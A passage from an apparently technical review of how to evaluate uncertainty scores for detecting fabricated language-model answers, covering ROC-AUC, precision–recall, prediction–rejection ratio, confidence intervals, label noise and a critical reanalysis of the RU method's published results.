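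A label can score well without using any probabilities. If it marks 85% of the bad answers and 15% of the good ones as fabrications, its ROC-AUC is 0.85 (counting ties as half), which is within RU's published range. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show that even a fairly inaccurate label could account for results like RU's.

In this example, about a quarter of the comparisons between a bad answer and a good one are between answers with the same label. If *q* is always above 0.5, the probabilities can affect only these comparisons. They could raise the ROC-AUC to as high as 0.98 or lower it to as low as 0.72. The experiment would show where RU falls between those limits.

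The baselines should also get the label. An easy way is to add 1 to the score of every fabrication, which places all fabrications above all other answers but keeps the original order within each group.

| Score | Refusal or correction | Fabrication | What comparing it with RU would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 0 | 1 | Whether the probabilities add anything |
| Label with ordinary probability | 1 − *q* | 2 − *q* | Whether reversing the probabilities helps |
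| Label with CCP | CCP score | 1 + CCP score | Whether CCP gains as much from the label |
| RU | 1 − *q* | *q* | |

All of these could be computed from the answers, labels and probabilities that RU already needs, plus the CCP scores from the original comparison. If the label alone did about as well as RU, the method could also work with closed models, since the label needs only the text of the answer.

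A related method shows what such a test can reveal. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduce FRANQ, which checks answers that a model writes with the help of retrieved documents. It estimates the probability *P* that the documents support a claim, then combines two estimates of whether the claim is true:

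FRANQ = *P* × (estimate if supported) + (1 − *P*) × (estimate if unsupported).

When the researchers used only the classifier that supplies *P*, its PR-AUC for finding false answers to short questions was 0.05 to 0.22 below that of the full method, depending on the model. The classifier alone therefore doesn't account for the full method's performance. But the full method beat the best ordinary uncertainty score by only 0.002 to 0.029, so sorting claims first helped a little, at least for this task.

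FRANQ also did consistently worse when the researchers replaced the probability *P* with a yes-or-no label. RU could avoid such a label by weighting its two formulas by the probability *P* that the answer is a fabrication, which gives a score of *P* × *q* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *q*). With a *q* of 0.8, changing *P* from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the score from 0.44 to 0.56. With a yes-or-no label that switches at 0.5, the same change would raise it from 0.2 to 0.8.

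The main version of FRANQ uses labelled examples to put its two estimates on the same scale. This calibration can flatten the relationship between confidence and truth but can't reverse it. If RU were calibrated in the same way, nearly all the training facts for fabrications would be false, so the model's confidence would probably make almost no difference to their scores. Scoring with RU would then be almost the same as scoring with the label alone.

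### Trap questions other than biographies

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested RU on other kinds of trap questions. The probability formulas would carry over unchanged, but the labelling would need a reworded stock refusal and a suitable source to search, such as a drug register for invented medicines or a species catalogue for invented plants.

Questions that make false claims about real things would need a different check. If a user asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, a search for Einstein will succeed whatever the model answers. An answer that invents a year would then count as a correction and get a low score if the model was confident. To label it properly, the software would have to check the claim about the prize, which is much harder than checking whether a person exists.

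Prompting a model for the label avoids building a new search for each subject, but the test is more likely to be circular if the same model also supplies the ground truth. A tester who labels this way should use a different model, or preferably people, to grade the answers. Short answers would also need less work, because an answer with only one fact doesn't have to be split.

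## Computing and reading ROC-AUC for one score

To compute ROC-AUC, a tester needs an uncertainty score and a label of good or bad for each answer. In the simplest test with invented names, the tester labels fabrications as bad and refusals as good.

### From thresholds to an area

Suppose a model fabricates three answers, which score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and refuses twice, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2. A threshold flags every answer that scores at or above it. The hit rate is the share of fabrications flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of refusals flagged.

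| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. Here the curve has a height of 2/3 over the first half of the horizontal axis and 1 over the second half, so the area is 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83.

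Counting pairs gives the same number without a graph. Three fabrications and two refusals make six pairs. The fabrication has the higher score in five of them, and only the pair of 0.4 and 0.5 is the wrong way round, so the area is 5/6. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give the general formula, which in words is

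ROC-AUC = (pairs in which the bad answer scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs.

If the fabrication with 0.4 had scored 0.5, it would tie with a refusal, and the area would be 5.5/6, or 0.92. Ties matter most for scores with few possible values. NumSet, one of the scores Agnimo and colleagues tested, counts the different meanings among ten sampled answers, so it is always a whole number from 1 to 10. If the ten sampled biographies all differ for every question, NumSet is always 10 and the area is exactly 0.5. Code that counted ties as wins would give this useless score a perfect area of 1.

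An area below 0.5 means fabrications tend to score lower than refusals. The sign is worth checking first, because some software returns confidence instead of uncertainty. Agnimo and colleagues had to reverse two of their 46 scores for this reason. Reversing a score changes an area of *A* to 1 − *A*, so 0.83 becomes 0.17. A tester who reverses a score only after seeing a low result should check it on new questions, because choosing the better direction afterwards makes even a random score look slightly useful.

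The area also has a simple form for a yes-or-no label, such as "fabrication" or "not a fabrication". If *h* is the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the label ranks a pair correctly when it flags the fabrication and not the refusal, which happens in *h*(1 − *f*) of pairs. It ties when it flags both or neither. Adding half the ties gives

ROC-AUC = (1 + *h* − *f*) / 2.

A label that flags 80% of fabrications and 20% of refusals therefore has an area of 0.80. So does one that flags 60% of fabrications and no refusals, and so does one that flags every fabrication and 40% of refusals. These three labels would feel very different to a user.

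### Thresholds and calibration

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't indicate which one to use. Dividing all five scores in the example by 100 would leave the area at 0.83, but a warning threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing.

ROC-AUC doesn't show whether a score is calibrated, meaning that its values match real frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers that get a calibrated score of 0.8 are fabrications. Many uncertainty scores can't be read as probabilities. The negative logarithm of the sequence probability, for instance, has no upper limit.

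Agnimo and colleagues therefore also report the rank-calibration error, which works for scores on any scale. It divides the answers into ten equal groups by score and checks whether higher scores consistently go with lower average quality. Lower values are better. For Llama 2 13B's answers about nonexistent things, AttentionScore had a slightly higher ROC-AUC than CCP (0.87 against 0.85), so it separated the two kinds of answer at least as well overall. But its rank-calibration error was larger (0.17 against 0.08), so a rise in its value was a less consistent sign of a worse answer.

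### Why the base rate matters to a user

The base rate is the share of answers that are fabrications. It doesn't affect the expected ROC-AUC, because each comparison involves one fabrication and one refusal however many there are of each. This is convenient for research, but it hides how often a warning would be right. That share, called precision, is

precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the base rate.

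The table applies a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% to four sets of 2,000 answers. Three sets use the counts that Agnimo and colleagues report for nonexistent things. The fourth is an illustrative set from a chatbot that fabricates 5% of its answers.

| Answers from | Bad | Good | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Unflagged answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
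| Llama 2 7B | 1,928 | 72 | 1,542 | 14 | 99% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,875 | 125 | 1,500 | 25 | 98% | 79% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,665 | 335 | 1,332 | 67 | 95% | 55% |
| Illustrative chatbot | 100 | 1,900 | 80 | 380 | 17% | 1% |

The detector's ROC-AUC is 0.80 in every row. For Llama 2 7B, 99% of the answers it flags are bad, but so are 96% of all the model's answers. The last column is more informative, because it shows that 87% of the model's unflagged answers are also bad, so a user couldn't trust them.

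In the illustrative chatbot, by contrast, nearly all unflagged answers are good, but five out of six alarms are false, and users would soon learn to ignore them. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half the alarms to be right at the same hit rate. Everyday use is probably closer to this chatbot, since most people ask mainly about things that exist.

Changing the base rate leaves ROC-AUC the same only if the kinds of answers stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues added questions about real people to their trap questions, they changed the base rate, but they also added accurate biographies to the good answers, and these may score quite differently from refusals. An ROC-AUC measured on trap questions alone therefore can't be applied to ordinary use by adjusting the base rate.

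### How far chance can move the figure

An area computed from a few hundred answers would come out differently with another set of questions. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation, and a range of about two standard errors either side of the figure makes a rough 95% interval. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for it in 1982:

SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*mn*)}

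Here *A* is the area, *m* is the number of fabrications and *n* is the number of refusals. *Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*) is the estimated chance that two random fabrications both score higher than the same refusal, and *Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*) is the estimated chance that one fabrication scores higher than two random refusals.

For an area of 0.80, *Q*₁ is 0.667 and *Q*₂ is 0.711. If MulFactTrap's 385 answers were independent and split evenly between fabrications and refusals, the standard error would be about 0.02, and the interval would run from roughly 0.76 to 0.84. But a model's five answers about a name tend to get the same label. Treating each of the 77 questions as one unit gives a standard error of about 0.05 and an interval from 0.70 to 0.90. The correct interval is probably closer to this wider one.

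Fact-level results can mislead even more. If each answer had 12 facts, there would be 4,620 facts, and treating them as independent would give a tiny standard error even though they come from only 77 questions.

An uneven split also raises the standard error. With 346 fabrications and 39 refusals, 385 independent answers would give 0.03 instead of 0.02. The smaller group limits the precision, so adding answers to the larger group hardly helps. For an area of 0.80 with 1,928 bad answers and 72 good ones, the standard error is 0.020. Doubling the bad answers would leave it at 0.020, while doubling the good ones would lower it to 0.015. A tester whose model rarely refuses should look for more names it refuses, or add suitable real names as controls.

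### Resampling by question

The formula assumes that the scores follow a particular kind of distribution. Bootstrapping avoids this assumption by repeatedly drawing new samples from the actual results. For MulFactTrap, it would work like this:

1. Draw 77 questions at random from the 77, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take all five answers to each question drawn, as many times as the question appears.
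3. Compute ROC-AUC for this new set.
4. Repeat the process 1,000 times.

The standard deviation of the 1,000 areas estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a 95% interval. Drawing single answers instead of whole questions would usually make this interval too narrow. If several invented names come from the same real person, it is safer to draw those names as a group too. The area is undefined for a resample with no refusals. If this happens often, the test has too few refusals for a reliable estimate.

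Agnimo and colleagues used 1,000 resamples. They labelled one answer per question, so resampling answers was the same as resampling questions. The table compares their results for CCP on nonexistent things with those from the Hanley–McNeil formula.

| Model | Good answers | ROC-AUC | Standard error by formula | Standard deviation by resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 125 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
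| Llama 2 7B | 72 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 13B | 335 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The formula gives similar figures, but lower ones for the two models with few refusals. The resampling figure gives Llama 2 7B a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.72, even though the test had 2,000 questions. CCP was probably better than chance for this model, but it could have been anywhere from barely useful to fairly good.

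### What wrong labels do

Resampling can't correct wrong labels. In the example with five answers, if the judge model mislabels the fabrication that scored 0.4 as a refusal, the remaining fabrications score 0.9 and 0.6, the answers labeled refusals score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the area rises from 0.83 to 1. If it mislabels the fabrication that scored 0.9 instead, the area falls to 0.50. The change in the area therefore depends on which answers the judge mislabels, as well as how many.

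Ielanskyi and colleagues work out how far mistakes unrelated to the score pull the area towards 0.5. When the test has equal numbers of good and bad answers and the judge flips each label with probability *p*, the expected result is

observed area = true area × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*.

With 5% of labels flipped, a true area of 0.80 becomes 0.77, and with 20% flipped, it becomes 0.68. A score no better than chance stays at 0.5.

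Santilli and colleagues derive a version that also covers unequal groups. It simplifies to

observed area = 0.5 + (true area − 0.5) × (*a* + *g* − 1),

where *a* is the share of answers labelled bad that really are bad, and *g* is the share of answers labelled good that really are good.

A small rate of labelling errors can distort the area far more when one group is small. The judge labelled 72 of Llama 2 7B's answers as refusals. If it had mistaken just 1% of the model's fabrications for refusals, about 19 of those 72 labels would be wrong, and *g* would be 0.74. A true area of 0.80 would then appear as 0.72, even if the judge had mistaken no refusals for fabrications. With equal groups, flipping 1% of labels would lower the area only to 0.79.

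This could explain part of the weak performance of uncertainty scores on nonexistent things. Agnimo and colleagues haven't compared their judge's labels with human ones. A tester should read every answer in the smaller group (only 72 for Llama 2 7B) and a random sample of the larger group, to find any refusals mislabelled as fabrications. But random labelling errors can't explain areas well below 0.5, because they move results towards 0.5 from both sides.

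### When the mistakes follow the score

Santilli and colleagues also show that the area is biased when the judge's mistakes depend on the score. It makes the score look better than it is if the judge is more likely to wrongly accept answers that the score rates as certain, and worse if the judge is more likely to wrongly accept answers rated as uncertain.

One experiment kept the answers and uncertainty scores fixed while changing how answers were labelled right or wrong. It covered eight uncertainty methods, four models, four sets of factual questions and seven labelling methods. Some labelling methods counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, others calculated how similar the two texts were in meaning, and others used a judge model. The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the labelling method.

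Four people then labelled each of 450 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge models' labels matched theirs best, while those from most word-overlap and similarity methods matched poorly. Much of the distortion came from answer length, which affected the labels and several scores. Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models for this reason, but advise checking them against human labels before using them on a new task.

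Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could improve an uncertainty score's ranking by choosing the labelling method. They counted how often each score ranked in the top three under the method that favoured it most, and compared this with the average result from several judge models. Perplexity ranked in the top three 12.5% of the time with the judges' average and 44.4% with its most favourable method. For a score based on the least probable token, the figure rose from 12.5% to 50%. A tester should therefore choose the labelling method before seeing any results.

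Judge models also add random variation. When Ielanskyi and colleagues labelled the same answers with different judges, prompts and temperatures, the resulting ROC-AUC values had a standard deviation of up to 0.04. If this variation were independent of a sampling error of 0.05, the combined standard error would be about 0.06.

To address this, they compute the area separately with each judge's labels and average the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten added little. All the judge calls in the study cost about $40, so even a small team could afford this. But averaging can't remove a mistake that every judge makes. If they all accept a biography of "Albert Einstan" as a true account of Einstein, the average may be wrong even though it varies little.

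Results can look stable even when judges disagree on many labels. In Agnimo and colleagues' study, changing the judge hardly affected the order of the scores, but the two judges agreed on only 72% of the labels for Mistral 7B's long answers.

With invented names, the judge's mistakes can correlate with the uncertainty score in several ways. For example, a judge that isn't told the name is invented may accept a fluent biography and reject a clumsy one. Perplexity would probably also be lower for the fluent one, so its ROC-AUC would be too high. To check for this, a tester can label a sample of answers by hand, split it into high-scoring and low-scoring halves, and compare the judge's error rates in the two. The tester should compare fabrications and refusals separately, because a good score puts more fabrications in the high-scoring half.

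### Precision–recall area

The precision–recall area (PR-AUC) is useful when bad answers are rare and the user mainly cares whether warnings are right. Recall is another name for the hit rate. PR-AUC is usually calculated as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each bad answer, going down the list from the highest score. In the five-answer example, precision is 1/1 at the first fabrication, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, for an average of 0.92.

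Unlike ROC-AUC, this figure depends on the base rate. A constant score gets a value equal to the base rate (0.60 in the example). Some software instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines. Agnimo and colleagues warn that this overstates the result, giving the constant score 0.80.

Their tests on supplied documents show how the base rate affects the precision–recall area. Human annotators distinguished statements that contradicted the document from statements that had no basis in it. Of Mistral 7B's answers, 67% contained at least one such statement and 16% contained both kinds. When the researchers changed the target from answers with any error to answers with both kinds, the best ROC-AUC rose only from 0.761 to 0.767, while the best precision–recall area fell from 0.842 to 0.344. A precision–recall area is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

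On Llama 2 7B's answers about nonexistent things, a constant score would get a precision–recall area of 0.96, so even a perfect score could do only slightly better. It makes more sense here to reverse the task and measure how well low scores identify refusals, because a constant score would then get only 0.04.

### Prediction–rejection ratio

The prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) suits a system that discards its most uncertain answers or sends them to a person. It measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the system removes more of them. The formula is

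PRR = (score's curve − random curve) / (perfect curve − random curve),

where each term is the area under a graph of average quality against the share of answers removed. Perfect removal gives 1, random removal gives 0, and a negative value means that the score removes good answers first.

In the example, each refusal has a quality of 1 and each fabrication has a quality of 0. The table shows the average quality of the answers that remain.

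| Answers kept | Removing the highest scores first | Perfect removal | Random removal, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

If we use these averages in place of the areas, PRR is 0.21 / 0.31, or about 0.68. For CCP on nonexistent things, Agnimo and colleagues found a PRR of 0.71 with Llama 2 13B, 0.33 with Mistral 7B and 0.19 with Llama 2 7B.

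PRR also works with graded quality, such as the share of a biography's facts that are true. ROC-AUC needs a cut-off to turn such grades into labels, and the choice can be awkward. For long answers, Agnimo and colleagues used a quality measure that rewards both accuracy and the number of supported facts, up to 32, and labelled answers scoring below 0.5 as bad. An answer with ten true facts and no false ones scores 0.476, so it is labelled bad.

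Moving the cut-off can change ROC-AUC. For Llama 2 13B, semantic entropy had a ROC-AUC of 0.58 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.68 with one of 0.7. But only 26 of the 1,999 answers counted as good at the higher cut-off, so the 0.68 is very uncertain. At 0.9 no good answers remained, so ROC-AUC was undefined.

The main weakness of PRR is that it averages over every removal rate, including ones no product would use. If a chatbot can withhold at most 10% of its answers, a score that works well only after removing 70% is no use to its developers. The full curve, or the average quality at the planned removal rate, would be more useful to them.

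### Hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

When users will see warnings, the most practical measure to report alongside ROC-AUC is the hit rate at a false-alarm rate they would tolerate. For example, the tester sets the threshold so that the score flags 10% of good answers, then reports the share of fabrications it catches. In the five-answer example, the score catches two of the three fabrications with no false alarms.

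The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on how common fabrications are. If 5% of answers were fabrications and a detector caught half of them, about 21% of its alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 72% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Setting a threshold for such a low false-alarm rate requires many good answers. With only 72 refusals, a 10% limit allows seven false alarms and a 1% limit allows none. Even with the 10% limit, the threshold's true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 17%. Testers should also choose the threshold on one set of questions and measure the hit and false-alarm rates on another, since a threshold fitted to a few refusals may work less well on new ones.

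## Comparing scores and models by ROC-AUC

Zhang and colleagues compared RU with six baselines. Two are predictive entropy and a length-normalised version of it. The other four are maximum probability and CCP, each calculated as both the mean and the maximum of an answer's fact scores. RU has two forms, one for whole answers and one for single facts.

The first table gives the ROC-AUC on the 77 trap questions.

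| Score | LLaMA3 8B | Vicuna 13B | ChatGLM3 6B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.535 | 0.680 | 0.651 | 0.747 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalised | 0.502 | 0.527 | 0.677 | 0.747 |
| CCP, mean | 0.746 | 0.684 | 0.803 | 0.732 |
| CCP, maximum | 0.730 | 0.649 | 0.761 | 0.781 |
| Maximum probability, mean | 0.735 | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| Maximum probability, maximum | 0.752 | 0.661 | 0.819 | 0.711 |
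| RU, whole answers | 0.744 | 0.866 | 0.778 | 0.888 |
| RU, single facts | 0.820 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.898 |

The second gives the results after they added 50 questions about real people.

| Score | LLaMA3 8B | Vicuna 13B | ChatGLM3 6B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.509 | 0.657 | 0.736 | 0.705 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalised | 0.514 | 0.604 | 0.737 | 0.726 |
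| CCP, mean | 0.803 | 0.712 | 0.677 | 0.679 |
| CCP, maximum | 0.791 | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| Maximum probability, mean | 0.785 | 0.747 | 0.723 | 0.724 |
| Maximum probability, maximum | 0.780 | 0.723 | 0.712 | 0.741 |
| RU, whole answers | 0.691 | 0.900 | 0.764 | 0.856 |
| RU, single facts | 0.739 | 0.899 | 0.752 | 0.875 |

One of the two forms of RU has the highest ROC-AUC in six of the eight columns. The exceptions are ChatGLM3 on the trap questions, where three of the four CCP and maximum-probability baselines beat both forms of RU, and LLaMA3 on the mixed set, where all four do.

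### How large the gain is

RU's average gain over the best baseline is smaller in the published figures than the 0.1 to 0.2 stated in the paper's abstract. For each model, the next table shows the ROC-AUC of the better form of RU minus that of the best baseline.

| Questions | LLaMA3 8B | Vicuna 13B | ChatGLM3 6B | Mistral 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | +0.067 | +0.156 | −0.078 | +0.117 | +0.066 |
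| Mixed | −0.063 | +0.153 | +0.027 | +0.134 | +0.063 |

In the results section, Zhang and colleagues report the same 0.1 to 0.2 gain over "the baseline methods", omitting the word "best". This wording fits the data better, as other ways of choosing the baseline show.

| Comparison | Mean gain, trap | Mean gain, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| RU for whole answers, against each model's best baseline | 0.044 | 0.046 |
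| Better form of RU, against each model's best baseline | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| RU for single facts, against the baseline with the best average | 0.076 | 0.071 |
| RU for single facts, against the average of all six baselines | 0.128 | 0.109 |
| RU for single facts, against predictive entropy | 0.179 | 0.164 |
| RU for single facts, against length-normalised entropy | 0.219 | 0.171 |

Picking the best of six baselines separately for each model somewhat disadvantages RU, because the winner is often a score that happened to do well on that set of answers. The third row avoids this by using the same baseline for all four models, but the gain is still below 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only when the comparison includes the entropy baselines, either alone or with other baselines.

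The first row is probably the fairest for another reason. All the baseline figures are for whole answers, while RU's fact-level figures treat each fact as a separate item. Zhang and colleagues give no fact-level results for CCP or maximum probability, although both were designed to score facts. RU leads for LLaMA3 on the trap questions only when its fact-level figure is compared with the baselines' whole-answer figures. Its whole-answer form scored 0.744, slightly below the best baseline's 0.752.

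### Whether chance could explain it

Zhang and colleagues report no error bars. With 77 questions, each ROC-AUC near 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The standard error of the difference between two scores is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂),

where *r* is the correlation between the two ROC-AUC figures across repeated samples of questions. Two similar scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes their difference easier to measure. If both standard errors are 0.05, a gain has to exceed about 0.14 to stand out from chance when *r* is 0, about 0.10 when *r* is 0.5, and about 0.06 when *r* is 0.8.

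RU's scores are unlikely to correlate highly with the baselines' because RU reverses the probabilities for fabrications, so among those answers it tends to rank high what the baselines rank low. With *r* near 0, only Vicuna's gain of 0.156 on the trap questions would clearly exceed chance. Mistral's 0.117 would be borderline, and LLaMA3's gain and ChatGLM3's loss would be weak evidence of any difference. The mixed set has 127 questions, which lowers the threshold to about 0.11, so the gains for both Vicuna and Mistral would exceed it. This is decent evidence that RU beat these baselines on two of the four models, but the mixed set includes all the trap questions, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

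The average gain is less certain than the gains for Vicuna and Mistral because results differ so much between models. The four trap-question differences have a standard deviation of about 0.10, and their mean of 0.066 has a standard error of about 0.05, so testing four other models could easily have produced an average near zero.

A paired test would replace these guesses about *r* with a measurement. Agnimo and colleagues use one to compare uncertainty scores with answer length. They resample the answers 1,000 times, compute both ROC-AUCs on each resample, and take the middle 95% of the differences. For MulFactTrap, a tester would resample whole questions, subtract the highest of the six baseline ROC-AUCs from RU's in each resample, and check whether the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero.

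Choosing the best baseline again in every resample accounts for the role of chance in the original choice. Agnimo and colleagues add that each interval covers only one comparison. Someone who tests 45 scores against one equally good baseline should expect about two to look different by luck.

### Problems with the baselines

The entropy baselines may be weak because of the printed formula, which includes only the tokens the model wrote and omits the minus sign. Even with the sign restored, the formula can give a nearly certain word and a very surprising one about the same score.

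The formula may come from confusing two ways of computing entropy. One sums −*p* ln *p* over the whole vocabulary. The other averages −ln *p* over randomly sampled tokens, where likely tokens already count for more because they are sampled more often. Multiplying each sampled term by *p* as well counts the probability twice.

Computing entropy correctly might not have improved its score. Agnimo and colleagues computed it over the full vocabulary, and its ROC-AUC on nonexistent things averaged only 0.44. Still, the claimed gain shouldn't rest on the entropy rows. Without them, RU for single facts beats the average baseline by 0.092 on the trap questions and 0.080 on the mixed set.

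The missing minus sign would reverse the ranking, and there are signs of a reversal in the results. Zhang and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation between each score and the verdict on the answer. For a yes-or-no verdict, this is just another way of expressing ROC-AUC. If few scores tie,

Spearman's correlation = √(12*b*(1 − *b*)) × (*A* − 0.5),

where *A* is the ROC-AUC and *b* is the share of bad answers. The correlation must therefore be negative whenever the ROC-AUC is below 0.5, and positive whenever it is above.

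Four of the 16 entropy results break this rule. For length-normalised entropy on Vicuna's trap answers, the published ROC-AUC is 0.527 but the correlation is −0.043. The two would fit the formula if the ROC-AUC were 0.473. Zhang and colleagues, or their software, therefore seem to have subtracted ROC-AUCs below 0.5 from 1. The changes are small and favour the baselines, but they hide that entropy ranked those answers slightly worse than chance.

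The same formula gives a rough check on whether all the scores were computed on the same answers. On Vicuna's trap answers, RU for whole answers has a ROC-AUC of 0.866 and a correlation of 0.593, which implies a 68/32 split between the two verdicts. CCP's figures for the same model imply an even split. The table gives the implied share of the larger group, which could be the good answers or the bad ones.

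| Model | RU, whole answers | CCP and maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | 63% | 58% |
| Vicuna 13B | 68% | 50% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 83% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 60% |

For LLaMA3 and Vicuna, the evaluation differed in some way between RU and the baselines. A refusal may contain no facts, so CCP and maximum probability may have had nothing to score. If Zhang and colleagues left those answers out, they tested RU and the baselines on different sets, which partly explains the differences in ROC-AUC. If they gave all such answers the same value, the sets would match, but the ties would still distort the implied split. The released code may show which they did.

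Spearman's correlation repeats the ranking information in ROC-AUC, so RU's high Spearman correlations aren't further evidence. The paper also reports Pearson's correlation, which depends on the spacing of the scores. It tends to be higher for scores that fall into two clumps, as RU's do, because the verdicts also take only two values. On ChatGLM3's trap answers, RU for whole answers has a higher Pearson correlation than the mean of maximum probability (0.46 against 0.39), although its ROC-AUC is lower (0.778 against 0.856).

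Besides the label-based baselines described earlier, the comparison lacks a score based on disagreement between answers. Such scores often beat CCP on ordinary biographies, and Zhang and colleagues had already sampled five answers to each question.

### Why figures for different models don't compare

RU for single facts scored 0.898 on Mistral and 0.765 on ChatGLM3. Each model wrote its own answers, so the two figures come from different tests and don't show that Mistral's probabilities indicate fabrication better than ChatGLM3's.

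The way a model refuses can greatly change its ROC-AUC, even when its fabrications get the same scores. Suppose two models write equally fluent fabrications, all with an uncertainty score of 0.3. One always refuses with the same stock sentence, which scores 0.1, so its ROC-AUC is 1. The other refuses in varied, conversational language, which scores 0.4, so its ROC-AUC is 0.

Agnimo and colleagues' results on nonexistent things show how much answer style can matter. The table compares two uncertainty scores with the number of tokens in the answer.

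| Model | Token count | CCP | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

CCP and the token count both have a far higher ROC-AUC on Llama 2 13B than on Mistral or Llama 2 7B, even though the token count contains no information about the model's confidence. Llama 2 13B's refusals and fabrications probably differ more in length, which would make them easier to tell apart by almost any score that grows with length. CCP's ROC-AUC is higher than the token count's by 0.05 on Mistral and 0.07 on Llama 2 7B, but lower by 0.02 on Llama 2 13B.

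The mix of good and bad answers also varies by model, with implied splits on the trap questions ranging from 60–40 for Mistral to 83–17 for ChatGLM3. This doesn't change the expected ROC-AUC by itself, but it makes ChatGLM3's figures less precise. The good answers may also differ in kind. Distinguishing a fabrication from a plain refusal is a different task from distinguishing it from a correction, which is itself a biography.

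It is safer to compare uncertainty scores on the same model's answers, and to repeat the comparison for several models. To compare the models themselves, a tester could compute the probabilities each one assigns to a shared set of answers, but this would measure how well a model recognises fabrications in general, including ones it would never have written.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that models trained to follow instructions fabricate less than their base versions. This comparison can't support that conclusion either, because it doesn't include both versions of any of the four models.

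### What mixing real and invented names rewards

Adding real people makes a test more realistic, but it also allows a score to do well by separating odd names from ordinary ones. Suppose a model answers each of the 127 questions in the mixed set once, with 50 bad answers and 27 good ones about invented people, and 10 bad answers and 40 good ones about real people (illustrative figures). A useless score, based only on the name in the question, is 1 for every answer about an invented name and 0 for every answer about a real one.

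On the trap questions alone, all its values tie and its ROC-AUC is 0.5. On the mixed set, it compares 60 bad answers with 67 good ones:

| Bad answer about | Good answer about | Pairs | ROC-AUC within these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | Invented name | 1,350 | 0.5 |
| Invented name | Real name | 2,000 | 1 |
| Real name | Invented name | 270 | 0 |
| Real name | Real name | 400 | 0.5 |
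| All | All | 4,020 | 0.72 |

The name-checking score's overall ROC-AUC of 0.72 is about the same as CCP's average on the actual mixed set. It would rise to 0.82 if every answer about a real person were good. About half of the comparisons pair a fabrication about an invented person with a good answer about a real one, and the score ranks all of these correctly by checking the name. Only a third test whether it can tell fabrications from good answers when both are about invented people.

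RU could benefit in this way because its label depends partly on whether a search finds the person in Wikidata. But in the published results, adding real names didn't consistently raise scores. For whole answers, RU's score rose by 0.034 on Vicuna and fell by 0.014 to 0.054 on the other three models. The mean form of CCP rose by 0.057 on LLaMA3 and fell by 0.125 on ChatGLM3. Biographies of real people that contained a few errors may have cancelled out any advantage from recognising names, since those answers are bad even though the name is familiar.

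Reporting ROC-AUC separately for each of the four kinds of pair would show what a score detects, and would require no new answers or labels. The pairs in the first row are the most relevant to invented names, and those in the last row show whether the score also detects errors about real people.

### Length as a rival explanation

One way length can distort a comparison is through labelling errors, which Santilli and colleagues studied. If a labelling method wrongly marks long answers as bad, any score that rises with length will look better than it is. They included two baselines that measured only length, one in tokens and one in characters. These were competitive with real uncertainty scores when labels were based on word overlap or similarity of meaning, but ranked last when judge models provided the labels. They suggest that the same bias inflated the ranking of sequence probability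 in an earlier benchmark.

Ielanskyi and colleagues found a similar effect when they looked for the labelling method that most favoured each score. Answer length ranked among the top three scores 31% of the time when the labels came from the average of several judges, and 56% of the time when they came from the method that most favoured it.

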